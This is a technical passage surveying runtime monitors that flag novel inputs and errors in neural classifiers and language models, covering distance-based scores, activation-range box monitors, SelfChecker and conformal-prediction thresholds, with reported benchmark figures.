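The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales distance by the normal variation in each direction. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and the two are uncorrelated. A point 2 units from the mean gets an ordinary score of 1 if it lies in the first direction, but 16 if it lies in the second.

On a CIFAR-10 network, this distance detected 55% of house-number images at the usual threshold, compared with 32% for softmax confidence. Adding a small perturbation to each input and combining distances from several layers raised the figure to 96%. Lee and colleagues weighted the layers by training a small detector on validation samples.

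The Mahalanobis method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, with the same spread for every class. Its distances are unreliable when the features don't fit that description. In the ReAct experiments on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis monitor accepted 87% of novel images, and its AUROC of 0.55 was barely better than guessing. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes, because the clouds are harder to estimate with 1,000 classes than with ten.

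### Distance to the nearest training examples

The *k-th nearest neighbour* score makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale every feature vector to length 1 and score a new input by the k-th smallest distance from h/‖h‖ to the stored training vectors. They chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. With k this large, one stray training image cannot make an unfamiliar input look familiar.

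In a statistical test of the features, no class followed the bell-shaped distribution that the Mahalanobis score assumes. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR@95 of 29%, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis.

The method works best when the network clusters each class's features tightly. Sun and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on the raw features of an ordinary classifier, so they scale the vectors. Retraining the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, lowered the FPR@95 further to 11%, but a developer who can't change the primary model can't do this. The monitor also has to store the training features and search them for every prediction, although fast approximate search takes only milliseconds.

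Distances between features ignore which directions the classifier uses to tell its classes apart. Logits have the opposite weakness: if h changes in a direction perpendicular to all the weight vectors w_i, the logits do not change at all. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two. They find the directions in which training features vary most, and measure the length r of the part of h that lies outside them. They multiply r by a constant α, so that it is on the same scale as the largest logits, and treat the result as the logit of an extra "novel" class. The softmax probability of this class is the score. It ranks inputs in the same order as

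αr − log Σ_j e^{z_j}

which is simply the energy score plus the leftover feature length. On four OOD datasets for ImageNet, ViM had an average AUROC of 0.909 with a large convolutional network, against 0.866 for the best earlier score.

### Near and far novelty

Novel classes that resemble known ones are harder to detect. The sign classifier from the beginning only needed features that separate stop, give-way and speed-limit signs, such as the shape of the border. A photograph of a kitchen has few of these features, but a European roadworks sign is a triangle with a red border, much like a give-way sign. Its feature vector may therefore land among those of real give-way signs, and its logits may be just as high. Any threshold strict enough to flag it would also flag many give-way signs. The detail that distinguishes the two may be missing from h because the classifier never needed it.

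Early papers already showed that novel inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text. Softmax confidence separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but from blog posts, which are closer to newspaper style, with only 0.61. The contrastive nearest-neighbour monitor accepted 11% of novel images on average, but 39% of those from CIFAR-100, which closely resemble the images in CIFAR-10.

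Examples of near novelty help a great deal where developers can find them. MonuMAI, an app that recognises four architectural styles found in Spain, has received thousands of photographs from users over more than four years. Many show other styles or subjects that aren't monuments. In *SeNeDiF-OOD*, Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues (2026) applied four checks in order, from far novelty to near: whether the image is an ordinary photograph, whether it contains a building, whether the building is a monument, and whether the style is one of the four. For the last check, they retrained the app's classifier to be uncertain about monuments from elsewhere in the world, and flagged predictions whose confidence was spread over several styles.

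The test set had 1,038 images of known styles and 5,316 other images. The original app rejected an image only if it found no architectural elements, and 41% of the images it accepted were of a known style. Adding the four checks raised this to 88%, but the app then accepted only 76% of the known-style images, down from 90%. Wrong acceptances fell from about 1,330 to 105, while wrong rejections of known-style images rose from about 105 to 250. Because the baseline was a weak existing filter rather than a single modern score, the comparison doesn't show how much the sequence of checks itself contributes.

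### Which scores lead in 2025 and 2026

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on four sets of known classes. They used a convolutional network trained from scratch in three ways and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, fine-tuned from pretrained weights. They sorted the out-of-distribution datasets into near, middle and far by distance in the feature space of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text. For each setting, they reported which scores were statistically tied for first place.

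No score was in the leading group in every setting. For errors on known classes, scores based on softmax probabilities led on both architectures. On the convolutional network, energy and the largest logit were best for near novelty. For far novelty, scores that use the geometry of the features led, such as CTM, which compares the direction of h with the class means, and fDBD, which measures how far h is from the boundaries between classes. Some of the leaders changed with the training method. With Deep Gamblers, which trains the network with an extra option to decline, Mahalanobis distance joined the leading group for far novelty. On the fine-tuned transformer, no family dominated for near novelty, and scores that measure the part of the features outside their main directions, including ViM, did well for more distant novelty.

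They link these differences to how tightly each class's features cluster and how closely the clusters line up with the weights w_i. Both the clustering and the alignment were much stronger in the convolutional networks than in the transformers. They could predict a shortlist of good scores for a second convolutional architecture from these measurements alone. The shortlist reduced the shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single score. But on ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size, so this isn't yet a general way to choose a monitor.

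A score that works well on one architecture can fail on another. Pasarkar and Dieng tested 12 scores on three ImageNet networks in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). ASH, a relative of ReAct that removes most activations and rescales the rest, had an average FPR@95 of 37% on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. On a vision transformer, its average was 96%, which is no better than flagging inputs at random.

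The novelty score VNS measures how much an input would add to the diversity of each class's training features. An input that points in the same main direction as a class adds little diversity to it. VNS computes the added diversity for the most probable classes, weights the results by the classifier's confidences, and can subtract a similar measure for the whole training set.

The table gives the percentage of novel images that five of the scores accepted (FPR@95). SSB-Hard and NINCO contain classes close to those of ImageNet. NINCO comes from *In or Out?* (2023), and people inspected its images to remove any that showed known classes. iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, is the easier test. GEN measures how widely the softmax probabilities are spread, and AdaSCALE rescales the activations separately for each image. RMDS++ computes a Mahalanobis score on features scaled to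 length 1, then subtracts the distance to the mean of the whole training set.

| Score | ResNet-50: SSB-Hard | ResNet-50: NINCO | ResNet-50: iNaturalist | Transformer: SSB-Hard | Transformer: NINCO | Transformer: iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 74 | 57 | 43 | 86 | 77 | 42 |
| GEN | 76 | 55 | 26 | 82 | 59 | 23 |
| AdaSCALE | 58 | 46 | 8 | 86 | 63 | 36 |
| RMDS++ | 81 | 53 | 30 | 85 | 45 | 14 |
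| VNS | 75 | 54 | 7 | 84 | 45 | 17 |

AdaSCALE leads on both hard sets with the ResNet-50 but falls behind on the transformer, where RMDS++ and VNS do much better on NINCO. VNS has the best average over the three networks and is much faster than RMDS++. On the ResNet-50, VNS took 0.8 milliseconds per image, including the network itself, compared with 65 for RMDS++. In the hardest setting, SSB-Hard with the transformer, even the best score accepts 82% of novel images.

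The choice of known classes can matter as much as the network. When Pasarkar and Dieng used CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the novel ones, the nearest-neighbour score was the best of the 12, with an FPR@95 of 38% against 53% for softmax confidence. When they swapped the two datasets, it was second to last, at 73% against 59% for softmax confidence. A developer therefore has to test several scores on the primary model, preferably with novel classes that resemble the known ones, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Tuning is also difficult without such classes. Pasarkar and Dieng tuned VNS on images of random noise, and acknowledge that these may not represent what a deployed system encounters.

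### Errors of language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice is a classification whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) used this to adapt two novelty scores to language models. They count any incorrect answer as a hallucination, so their experiments test how well the scores detect errors, not novel classes.

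The more successful of the two was fDBD. If the model prefers token a, the distance from h to the boundary with another token c is approximately

(z_a − z_c) / ‖w_a − w_c‖

One score measures how far the feature vector h would have to move for the model to choose a different token. The method computes this distance for each alternative token, divides it by ‖h − μ‖, where μ is the average feature vector in training, and averages the results. The other score, NCI, measures how closely h − μ points in the direction of the chosen token's weights.

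Both scores need changes to work on a language model. Few people have the training data needed to compute μ, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits of all tokens vary least, which they can calculate from the last layer's weights. Most of the vocabulary is irrelevant at any step, so fDBD considers only the k most likely alternatives, where k is often 100 or 1,000. They then average the score over the answer's tokens and flag the answer if the average is too low.

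They tested this on one set of commonsense questions and two of mathematics problems, and compared it with *perplexity*, a standard measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own text. With the small model Llama-3.2-3B, fDBD had AUROCs of 0.69, 0.76 and 0.76, against 0.63, 0.70 and 0.73 for perplexity. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it reached 0.72, 0.77 and 0.78, against 0.62, 0.72 and 0.72, while maximum softmax probability was no better than guessing. In all six comparisons, fDBD also beat methods that generate three answers and check whether they agree. It takes much less computation than those methods, adding less than 1 millisecond to the 32 that Llama needed for each token.

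Even with these improvements, an AUROC of 0.76 means that a wrong answer scores better than a right one in about a quarter of random pairs. The advantage over other methods can also shrink on factual questions with answers of only a few tokens.

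## Checking hidden activations against ranges seen in training

Every score in the previous section needs a threshold, which is hard to choose without examples of novel inputs. Another family of monitors records the hidden activations that the primary model produced on its training data, and flags any input whose activations fall outside that record. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Researchers in that field call the record an *abstraction*, a simple shape that contains all the observed values and makes it easy to check whether a new value falls inside.

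### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded only whether each neuron was on or off. Many networks pass a neuron's value through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A neuron counts as on if the result is above zero, so a layer of 40 neurons gives a string of 40 ones and zeros. After training, the developer runs the training images through the network again and stores, for each class, the patterns of all correctly classified images. At run time, the monitor checks whether a new input's pattern is among those stored for the predicted class.

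The monitor also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ neurons. An exact match would be too strict, because 40 neurons allow about a trillion patterns and the training set contains very few of them. With three neurons and γ = 1, a monitor that stores 001 also accepts 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons and γ = 2, it accepts 820 others for each stored pattern. Cheng and colleagues call the full set of accepted patterns for a class the network's "comfort zone" for that class.

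The monitor was tested on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The last column below is calculated from that error rate and the other two columns.

| γ | Images flagged | Share of flags on errors | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

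A larger comfort zone tripled the monitor's precision, but the monitor then missed most of the errors. The trade-off looked better for stop signs in a network that recognises 43 types of German traffic sign. Raising γ from 0 to 3 cut the share of images flagged from 32.9% to 4.6%, and 54.5% of the remaining flags were on errors. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 240 images, in which flags fell from 79 to 11 and errors caught fell from 8 to 6. Neither test included novel classes, so both measure how well the monitor finds mistakes on known classes.

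On/off patterns treat an activation of 0.1 the same as one of 50. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes using two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals the activation falls in. But as the overview *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out, the number of bits that differ between two patterns then no longer has a clear physical meaning, so it is harder to decide which patterns are similar.

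### The box monitor step by step

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, kept the activation values themselves and stored their ranges. Building and running the monitor takes four steps:

1. Run the training data through the finished network, and record the activations of a late layer for every input that the network classifies correctly.
2. Group these vectors by class, then split each class into clusters of nearby vectors with the k-means algorithm. Keep adding clusters until another one brings little improvement.
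3. For each cluster, store the minimum and maximum of each neuron. These limits define a box with one dimension per neuron.
4. At run time, accept a prediction if the new activations lie inside at least one box of the predicted class. Otherwise flag it.

Clustering matters when a class produces separate groups of activations, as stop signs might by day and by night. A single box around both groups would also cover the empty space between them, and the monitor would accept any input whose activations fell there.

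A box over d neurons takes only 2d numbers to store, however large the training set. To monitor several layers, Henzinger and colleagues build a separate monitor for each layer and accept a prediction only if all the monitors accept it.

Their worked example has two classes, A and B, and a watched layer of two neurons. Four training inputs of class A give the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). With one cluster per class, the box for A runs from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. Five inputs of class B give (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), so the box for B runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second.

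Suppose the network predicts A for three new inputs. The monitor accepts the first, at (0.45, 0.47), because both values are within A's limits. It flags the second, at (0.20, 0.40), which is outside both boxes. It also flags the third, at (0.02, 0.35), which is inside B's box but outside A's.

The box for A also contains the point (0.30, 0.51), although no training input combined such a low first value with such a high second one. Henzinger and colleagues tried to exclude such empty corners with "octagons", which add limits on each pair of neurons. On MNIST, checking octagons took 121 seconds, while checking boxes took 2. Boxes on four layers detected more novel inputs than octagons on one layer and gave fewer false warnings.

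### What the two propositions guarantee

The first proposition is that the monitor always accepts the network's prediction for any input used to build it. This holds because each box is constructed to contain all the activations in its cluster. The proposition does not cover new inputs.

The second proposition covers new inputs, but it holds only if the boxes have *converged*, meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them. The monitor then flags only wrong predictions.

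Convergence is necessary because the monitor can give false warnings until its boxes can no longer grow. For example, suppose the network correctly classifies a new input of class A with activations (0.55, 0.49). The first value is above the limit of 0.52, so the monitor gives a false warning. If the developer adds this input to the training data, the limit rises to 0.55 and the warning disappears.

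In practice, no one can confirm that the boxes have converged, because convergence concerns every possible input from the known classes. Even with converged boxes, the guarantee covers only false warnings. The monitor still misses a novel input whose activations fall inside a box of the predicted class, and more training data can only make the boxes larger.

### Enlarging a box

A developer who can't collect more data can widen the boxes instead. A's range on the first neuron is centred at 0.41 and extends 0.11 to either side. Widening it by 10% gives limits of 0.289 and 0.531. The monitor would then accept a correctly classified input at (0.53, 0.48), which it flagged before. It would also accept a novel input at (0.29, 0.46), which it had been right to flag.

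Henzinger and colleagues measured this trade-off on MNIST with five known and five novel classes. Enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 was just enough to remove every false warning. They found this value from the results on the test images, but a developer would have to set it before seeing any novel inputs. The enlargement factor is effectively a threshold, so the developer avoids choosing one only if the boxes are left as they are.

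### Results on held-out classes

To create novel classes, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on the first k classes of a dataset and treated the rest as unknown. They varied k from 2 to 9 of the 10 classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. For German traffic signs, they reported results for up to 20 known classes out of 43. They compared the boxes with on/off patterns and with softmax thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99.

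The softmax thresholds did badly when few classes were known, because the networks also made confident predictions for novel images. Monitoring only the last hidden layer was enough on MNIST when most classes were known, but with few known classes, the monitor needed several layers to reach its best detection.

Henzinger and colleagues simulated convergence by also fitting boxes to the known-class images in the test set. This removed the false warnings, as it must under the second proposition, and often barely changed the number of novel inputs detected. The boxes for the traffic signs were too tight because there were fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so the researchers used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

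The monitor took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. The on/off monitor took about eight times as long on MNIST, although it checked one layer instead of four. It ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023) compare monitors on 38 tests in *SENA*. They scored each monitor with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its flags match the primary model's errors, whether on novel or known classes. The MCC is 1 for a perfect monitor and about 0 for random flagging. The table shows their average results for each type of test.

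| Monitor | Novel classes (16 tests) | Altered images (16 tests) | Adversarial attacks (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box monitor | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| SENA | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Energy | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Largest logit | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The proposed monitor, SENA, stores examples instead of ranges. For each class, it keeps the tenth of the correctly classified training examples that lie in the densest parts of the feature space. It flags a new input whose average distance to these examples exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, SENA compares the distances between pairs of correctly classified examples with the distances between correctly classified and misclassified examples. It places the threshold near the upper part of the range where the two sets of distances overlap.

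The box monitor and SENA detected novel classes clearly better than the other monitors, but both did much worse when the novel classes resembled the known ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the novel ones, the box monitor's MCC was 0.41 and SENA's was 0.38. Both also produced many false warnings on altered images.

The other three monitors were at a disadvantage in this comparison because Ferreira and colleagues set those monitors' thresholds on the training images. A network makes very few mistakes on its training images, so they gave little evidence of where errors begin. This setup is realistic, since a developer may have no better data, but part of the box monitor's lead may come from not needing a threshold rather than from detecting novelty better.

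### Leaving out misclassified training data

The first step of the method discards training inputs that the network misclassifies. Guérin and colleagues tested how much this matters with a network that misclassified only 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Even one such image can greatly enlarge a box, because the box's bounds are the minimum and maximum activations. In the two-neuron example, including a misclassified input of class A with activations (0.05, 0.30) would make the box for A more than seven times larger in area.

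They fitted one box per class, without clustering, and ran the monitor on the 54 scenarios of novel, altered and adversarial images described earlier. Fitting the boxes only on correctly classified data raised the average share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77. Average precision, counting a flag on any error as justified, was 0.68 either way, although a statistical test found a slight loss across the scenarios, too small to change the rounded average. Filtering the data this way is still worthwhile because it adds no computation once the monitor is running. Even so, nearly a third of the flags were false warnings in these tests, where the proportion of unusual images was far higher than most systems would meet.

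### From a yes-or-no answer to a score

A plain box gives the same answer for an input just outside its limits as for one far away. Several later monitors use more of the available information. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) adds a second check that uses a bell curve to judge whether each neuron's value is typical of training. A bell curve is less sensitive to a single extreme value than a minimum or maximum is. The clustered boxes capture which values tend to occur together, which separate curves miss. Henzinger's group also developed a graded distance for a monitor that learns new classes. Dario and colleagues apply boxes to the objects found by a runway detector.

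Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) turn the boxes into a novelty score in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. One version of the score counts how many monitored values fall outside their limits, and the other adds up how far outside they are. For class A above, the point (0.55, 0.49) has a count of 1 and a distance of 0.03. The point (0.20, 0.40) is too low on both neurons, by 0.10 and 0.05, so it has a count of 2 and a distance of 0.15. If a class has several boxes, the lowest score applies.

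If the classifier is unsure of the class, using only the predicted class's boxes is risky. The method can therefore compute a score s_k for every class k and average them, weighted by the softmax confidences p_k:

score = Σ_k p_k s_k

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, this averaging raised the AUROC of the count version from 0.918 to 0.951 for far novelty and from 0.755 to 0.786 for near novelty. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where the classifier rarely gives several classes similar probabilities.

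Yahiaoui and colleagues also extend the boxes to convolutional layers, which compute many feature maps, called channels, over the image. Limits on individual positions in a channel would be unreliable because different positions respond when an object moves across the image, so they monitor each channel's minimum, maximum and fraction of active positions. They cluster by the active fractions, much as Cheng and colleagues clustered by on/off patterns, and store about 70 boxes for a class with 5,000 training images.

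The table compares the averaged count score with the best of the other methods in each test. All figures are AUROCs, so they do not depend on a threshold. SCALE is related to ASH and rescales activations, and RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis score. ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

| Known classes and network | Far: boxes | Far: best other | Near: boxes | Near: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
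| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.945 | 0.935 (ViM) | 0.907 | 0.906 (nearest neighbour) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.887 | 0.829 (RMDS) | 0.800 | 0.813 (GEN) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.951 | 0.965 (SCALE) | 0.786 | 0.814 (SCALE) |
| ImageNet, ViT | 0.920 | 0.928 (ViM) | 0.823 | 0.801 (RMDS) |
| ImageNet, Swin | 0.930 | 0.932 (ViM) | 0.830 | 0.790 (GEN) |

Without the threshold problem, the boxes' advantage is much smaller than in the SENA comparison. They are still competitive in every row, and no other method matches them in all rows. Their clearest leads are for far novelty on CIFAR-100 and near novelty on the transformers, where many other scores do poorly.

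Monitoring more layers does not always help. On CIFAR-100, adding three convolutional layers to the second-to-last layer raised the AUROC for far novelty from 0.835 to 0.900, but lowered it for near novelty from 0.796 to 0.771. Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures. These features can reveal a very different image, but not a new class that looks like a known one.

### Boxes for a fine-tuned language model

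*LoRA-BAM* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses boxes to detect questions outside the subject that a language model was fine-tuned for. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the model's original weights unchanged and training small extra matrices alongside them. The first of these matrices condenses a layer's input into a short vector, which the monitor checks. Because there are no classes, the method clusters all the training questions together, instead of class by class, and flags a new question if its vector is outside every box.

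The vector of a rephrased question can fall just outside a tight box. To prevent this, the method widens the box in each dimension by Δ times the cluster's standard deviation, so it adds more margin where the training questions vary more. Wu and colleagues also add a term to the fine-tuning loss that pulls the vectors of a question and its paraphrase together.

They fine-tuned a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on medical exam questions and tested it on 100 questions from each of five other subjects. They set each monitor's threshold to accept 95% of medical questions. The table shows the percentage of questions each monitor flagged when the model was fine-tuned with the paraphrase term. Flags on paraphrased medical questions are false warnings.

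| Monitor | Medical, paraphrased | Anatomy | Biology | Nutrition | Law | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 3 | 55 | 58 | 91 | 95 | 84 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 7 | 25 | 49 | 35 | 96 | 77 |
| Cosine similarity | 9 | 17 | 41 | 26 | 97 | 81 |

The boxes' advantage is largest on anatomy and nutrition, which are close to medicine, but it depends on the extra loss term. After ordinary fine-tuning without that term, boxes with Δ = 1 flagged 9% of the paraphrased medical questions but only 22% of anatomy questions and 54% of computer science questions. Mahalanobis distance flagged 6%, 24% and 97%, respectively. A developer who receives an already fine-tuned model would therefore have little reason to prefer the boxes.

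The experiment also measures only whether a question is off-topic, not whether the model answers it wrongly.

### SelfChecker: comparing the layers with the final answer

Hidden layers can also reveal mistakes on ordinary inputs. Activations in an intermediate layer sometimes indicate the right class even though the network's final prediction is wrong. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, built a monitor called SelfChecker that looks for such disagreements between layers.

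For every layer and class, SelfChecker uses the training data to estimate the density of the class's activations across the layer's feature space. For a new input, it infers one class per layer, choosing the class with the highest density at the input's activations. If the inferred classes for at least half of the layers differ from the network's prediction, SelfChecker provisionally flags the prediction. In one example, a network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 1, while the inferred classes for its three convolutional layers were 1, 6 and 6. Two of the three differed from the prediction, so SelfChecker would flag it and could suggest 6 instead.

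Because some layers are misleading for some classes, SelfChecker tries every combination of layers on a labelled validation set and keeps the best combination for each predicted class. A second, weighted vote chooses a replacement label, and SelfChecker withdraws the flag if this vote supports the original prediction. On Fashion-MNIST with a 20-layer network, the second vote cut false warnings from 323 to 91, while errors caught fell only from 402 to 376.

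Averaged over ten pairings of datasets and networks, SelfChecker flagged 60.6% of wrong predictions and 2.0% of correct ones. Dissector, an earlier monitor that trains extra classifiers on the hidden layers, caught 60.1% of errors but gave false warnings on 7.7% of correct predictions. SelfChecker caught between 42% of errors on Fashion-MNIST and 84% on CIFAR-100.

These rates imply a substantial gain in accuracy on accepted inputs. For a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy would rise from 92.1% to 96.0%, and the monitor would accept 95.3% of the images. For a CIFAR-100 network, accuracy would rise from 66.8% to 92.3%, but the monitor would accept only 67.6% of the images.

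The replacement labels helped much less. They raised accuracy over all inputs by 0.14 percentage points on average for datasets with ten classes, and by 0.34 points at best. On CIFAR-100 they lowered it by about 0.65 points. If SelfChecker replaced every flagged label, the formula for correcting flagged cases and the figures for the same CIFAR-10 network imply that the original prediction was right in about 12.5% of flagged cases and the replacement in about 13%. SelfChecker was good at detecting wrong predictions, but its replacements were rarely right. Xiao and colleagues attribute the loss on CIFAR-100 to the larger number of classes and to having only 100 validation images per class. In their experience, the replacements help when there are more than 200 per class.

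SelfChecker also caught more failures in car-steering networks than SelfOracle, a monitor designed for driving. On one network, SelfChecker flagged 99% of abnormal steering predictions and SelfOracle flagged 77%, but SelfChecker also gave false warnings on more of the normal predictions (9.4%, compared with 7.3%). Abnormal predictions were rare, so only about a third of SelfChecker's flags were correct. Each check took 68 milliseconds, which Xiao and colleagues consider too slow for real-time driving. On the image classifiers, checks took 35 milliseconds on average, compared with less than one for the boxes.

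SelfChecker assumes that inputs in deployment resemble the training data, and Xiao and colleagues did not test it on novel classes. They suggest running a novelty detector first and applying SelfChecker to the inputs the detector accepts.

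## Setting the threshold with conformal prediction: sepsis alerts and malware detection

To use a score as a monitor, a developer has to choose a threshold. In many papers, the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. A developer can also collect labelled examples of right and wrong predictions and pick the threshold that best separates them. But the errors collected in advance may have different scores from the errors that occur in use.

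Suppose a score runs from 0 to 100, with higher values for less familiar inputs, and most correct predictions score below 30. The classifier's mistakes on ordinary test images are ambiguous cases that score between 20 and 40. The best threshold for catching those mistakes might be 25, even though it would also cause many false warnings. If the novel inputs that appear after deployment score above 60, a threshold of 50 would catch them all with hardly any false warnings. If they score between 15 and 25, the threshold of 25 would miss them.

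### Tuning on known threats

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much it helps to know in advance what the monitor will face. They tested 24 monitors: softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and the box monitor, each on two networks for three image collections. Each monitor faced nine "threats", one at a time, of the same kinds that Guérin and colleagues used: novel classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. The researchers tuned each threshold on four different sets of labelled predictions:

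- ordinary test images only
- ordinary images and the threat the monitor would face
- ordinary images and the eight other threats
- ordinary images and all nine threats

They then tested the threshold on new ordinary images mixed with new images of the one threat, and counted a flag as justified if the classifier had misclassified the image.

At first they chose the threshold with the best F1 score. In 116 of 864 experiments, this produced a monitor that flagged every test image. The cause was the mix of examples in the tuning sets. If 90% of the tuning examples are errors, flagging everything gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.9 and an F1 score of 0.95, which is hard to beat. They tried two remedies, duplicating examples of the rarer kind until the set was roughly balanced and replacing F1 with the *g-mean*, the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct predictions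 the monitor accepts. A monitor that flags everything accepts no correct predictions, so its g-mean is zero.

Tuning the monitor only on the threat it would later face worked best, as expected. Adding the other eight threats made the result worse. With those eight in the tuning set, including the threat the monitor would face made no significant difference, because its examples were too small a share of the set.

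Dang and colleagues use one attack on a CIFAR-10 network to explain the less obvious harm from extra threats. Some of the other threats are barely visible attacks that cause errors but get low scores, as familiar inputs do. Others are distorted images that get high scores even though the network still classifies them correctly. The scores of right and wrong predictions therefore spread out and overlap more than they do for any single threat. In this example, the threshold chosen using F1 was too low, and the one chosen using the g-mean was too high.

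For a developer who doesn't know what to expect, the study's results favour tuning the threshold on ordinary images alone, using the g-mean. The usual rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions did worse on both F1 and g-mean, whichever tuning set was used. These comparisons rank the approaches over 216 cases, so they show which tuning data is best but not how many more errors a poor threshold lets through.

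Conformal prediction uses ordinary data to guarantee a limit on how often a threshold will flag ordinary inputs. Estimating how many novel inputs the threshold will catch requires more than ordinary data.

### The conformal p-value

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that compare a new input with a set of reference examples. To build a novelty monitor, the developer sets aside n inputs from the known classes that played no part in training, and computes a score for each. These inputs are the *calibration set*. For a new input with score s, where higher scores mean less familiar inputs, the conformal p-value is

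p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration set, the n + 1 inputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new input's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank, from highest to lowest. If it is the k-th highest and there are no ties, k − 1 calibration scores lie above it, and its p-value is k/(n + 1). The chance of ranking k-th or higher is also k/(n + 1), so a monitor that flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less will flag at most 5% of inputs from that source. Ties can only make the p-value larger.

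With 199 calibration inputs, if three score at least as high as a new input, its p-value is (1 + 3)/200 = 0.02, and the monitor flags it at the 5% level. The monitor would still flag it if nine scored that high, because 10/200 is exactly 0.05. It therefore only has to store the tenth-highest calibration score and flag any input that scores above it.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new input. Without it, an input more extreme than all the calibration data would get a p-value of zero, however little data there was. Omitting it matters most when the calibration set is small. With 20 calibration inputs and no added 1, a monitor at the 5% level flags any input that is among the two most extreme of the 21, which happens to 9.5% of familiar inputs. With the added 1, the monitor needs at least 19 calibration inputs before it can flag anything at the 5% level.

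### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits how often the monitor flags inputs that are exchangeable with the calibration data to at most 5%. False warnings can therefore affect at most 5% of these inputs, and possibly fewer, because some flags may fall on real mistakes.

That figure is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With 199 calibration inputs, the flagging rate for one particular set has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so an unlucky developer could see 7% or 8% for as long as the monitor runs. With 1,999 inputs, it falls to 0.5 points. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) includes experiments in which a large share of users with unlucky calibration data would draw systematically invalid conclusions. The paper constructs stricter p-values whose guarantee holds, with high probability, for the developer's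 own calibration set.

The guarantee holds even if the score is a random number, but the monitor would then flag about 5% of familiar inputs and 5% of novel ones. The number of novel inputs it catches depends entirely on the score, and converting the score to a p-value doesn't increase that number.

Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee a minimum precision for the monitor, because precision also depends on the base rate of novel inputs. A developer who wants this kind of guarantee can collect inputs in batches and limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that fall on familiar inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers methods for doing this. The p-values in a batch depend on each other because they share a calibration set, but existing methods can handle this kind of dependence.

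The standard method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m p-values in a batch and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, where α is the permitted false discovery rate. It then flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. The method needs a large calibration set if novelties are rare. With 199 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 0.005, so in a batch of 1,000 with α at 10%, the method can't flag any inputs unless it flags at least 50.

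The guarantee also fails when ordinary inputs change. After a hospital buys new laboratory equipment, its patients' data may no longer be exchangeable with the calibration set, and the monitor may flag far more than 5% of patients. The extra flags can be a useful sign of drift, but the developer can no longer say how many of the flags are false warnings.

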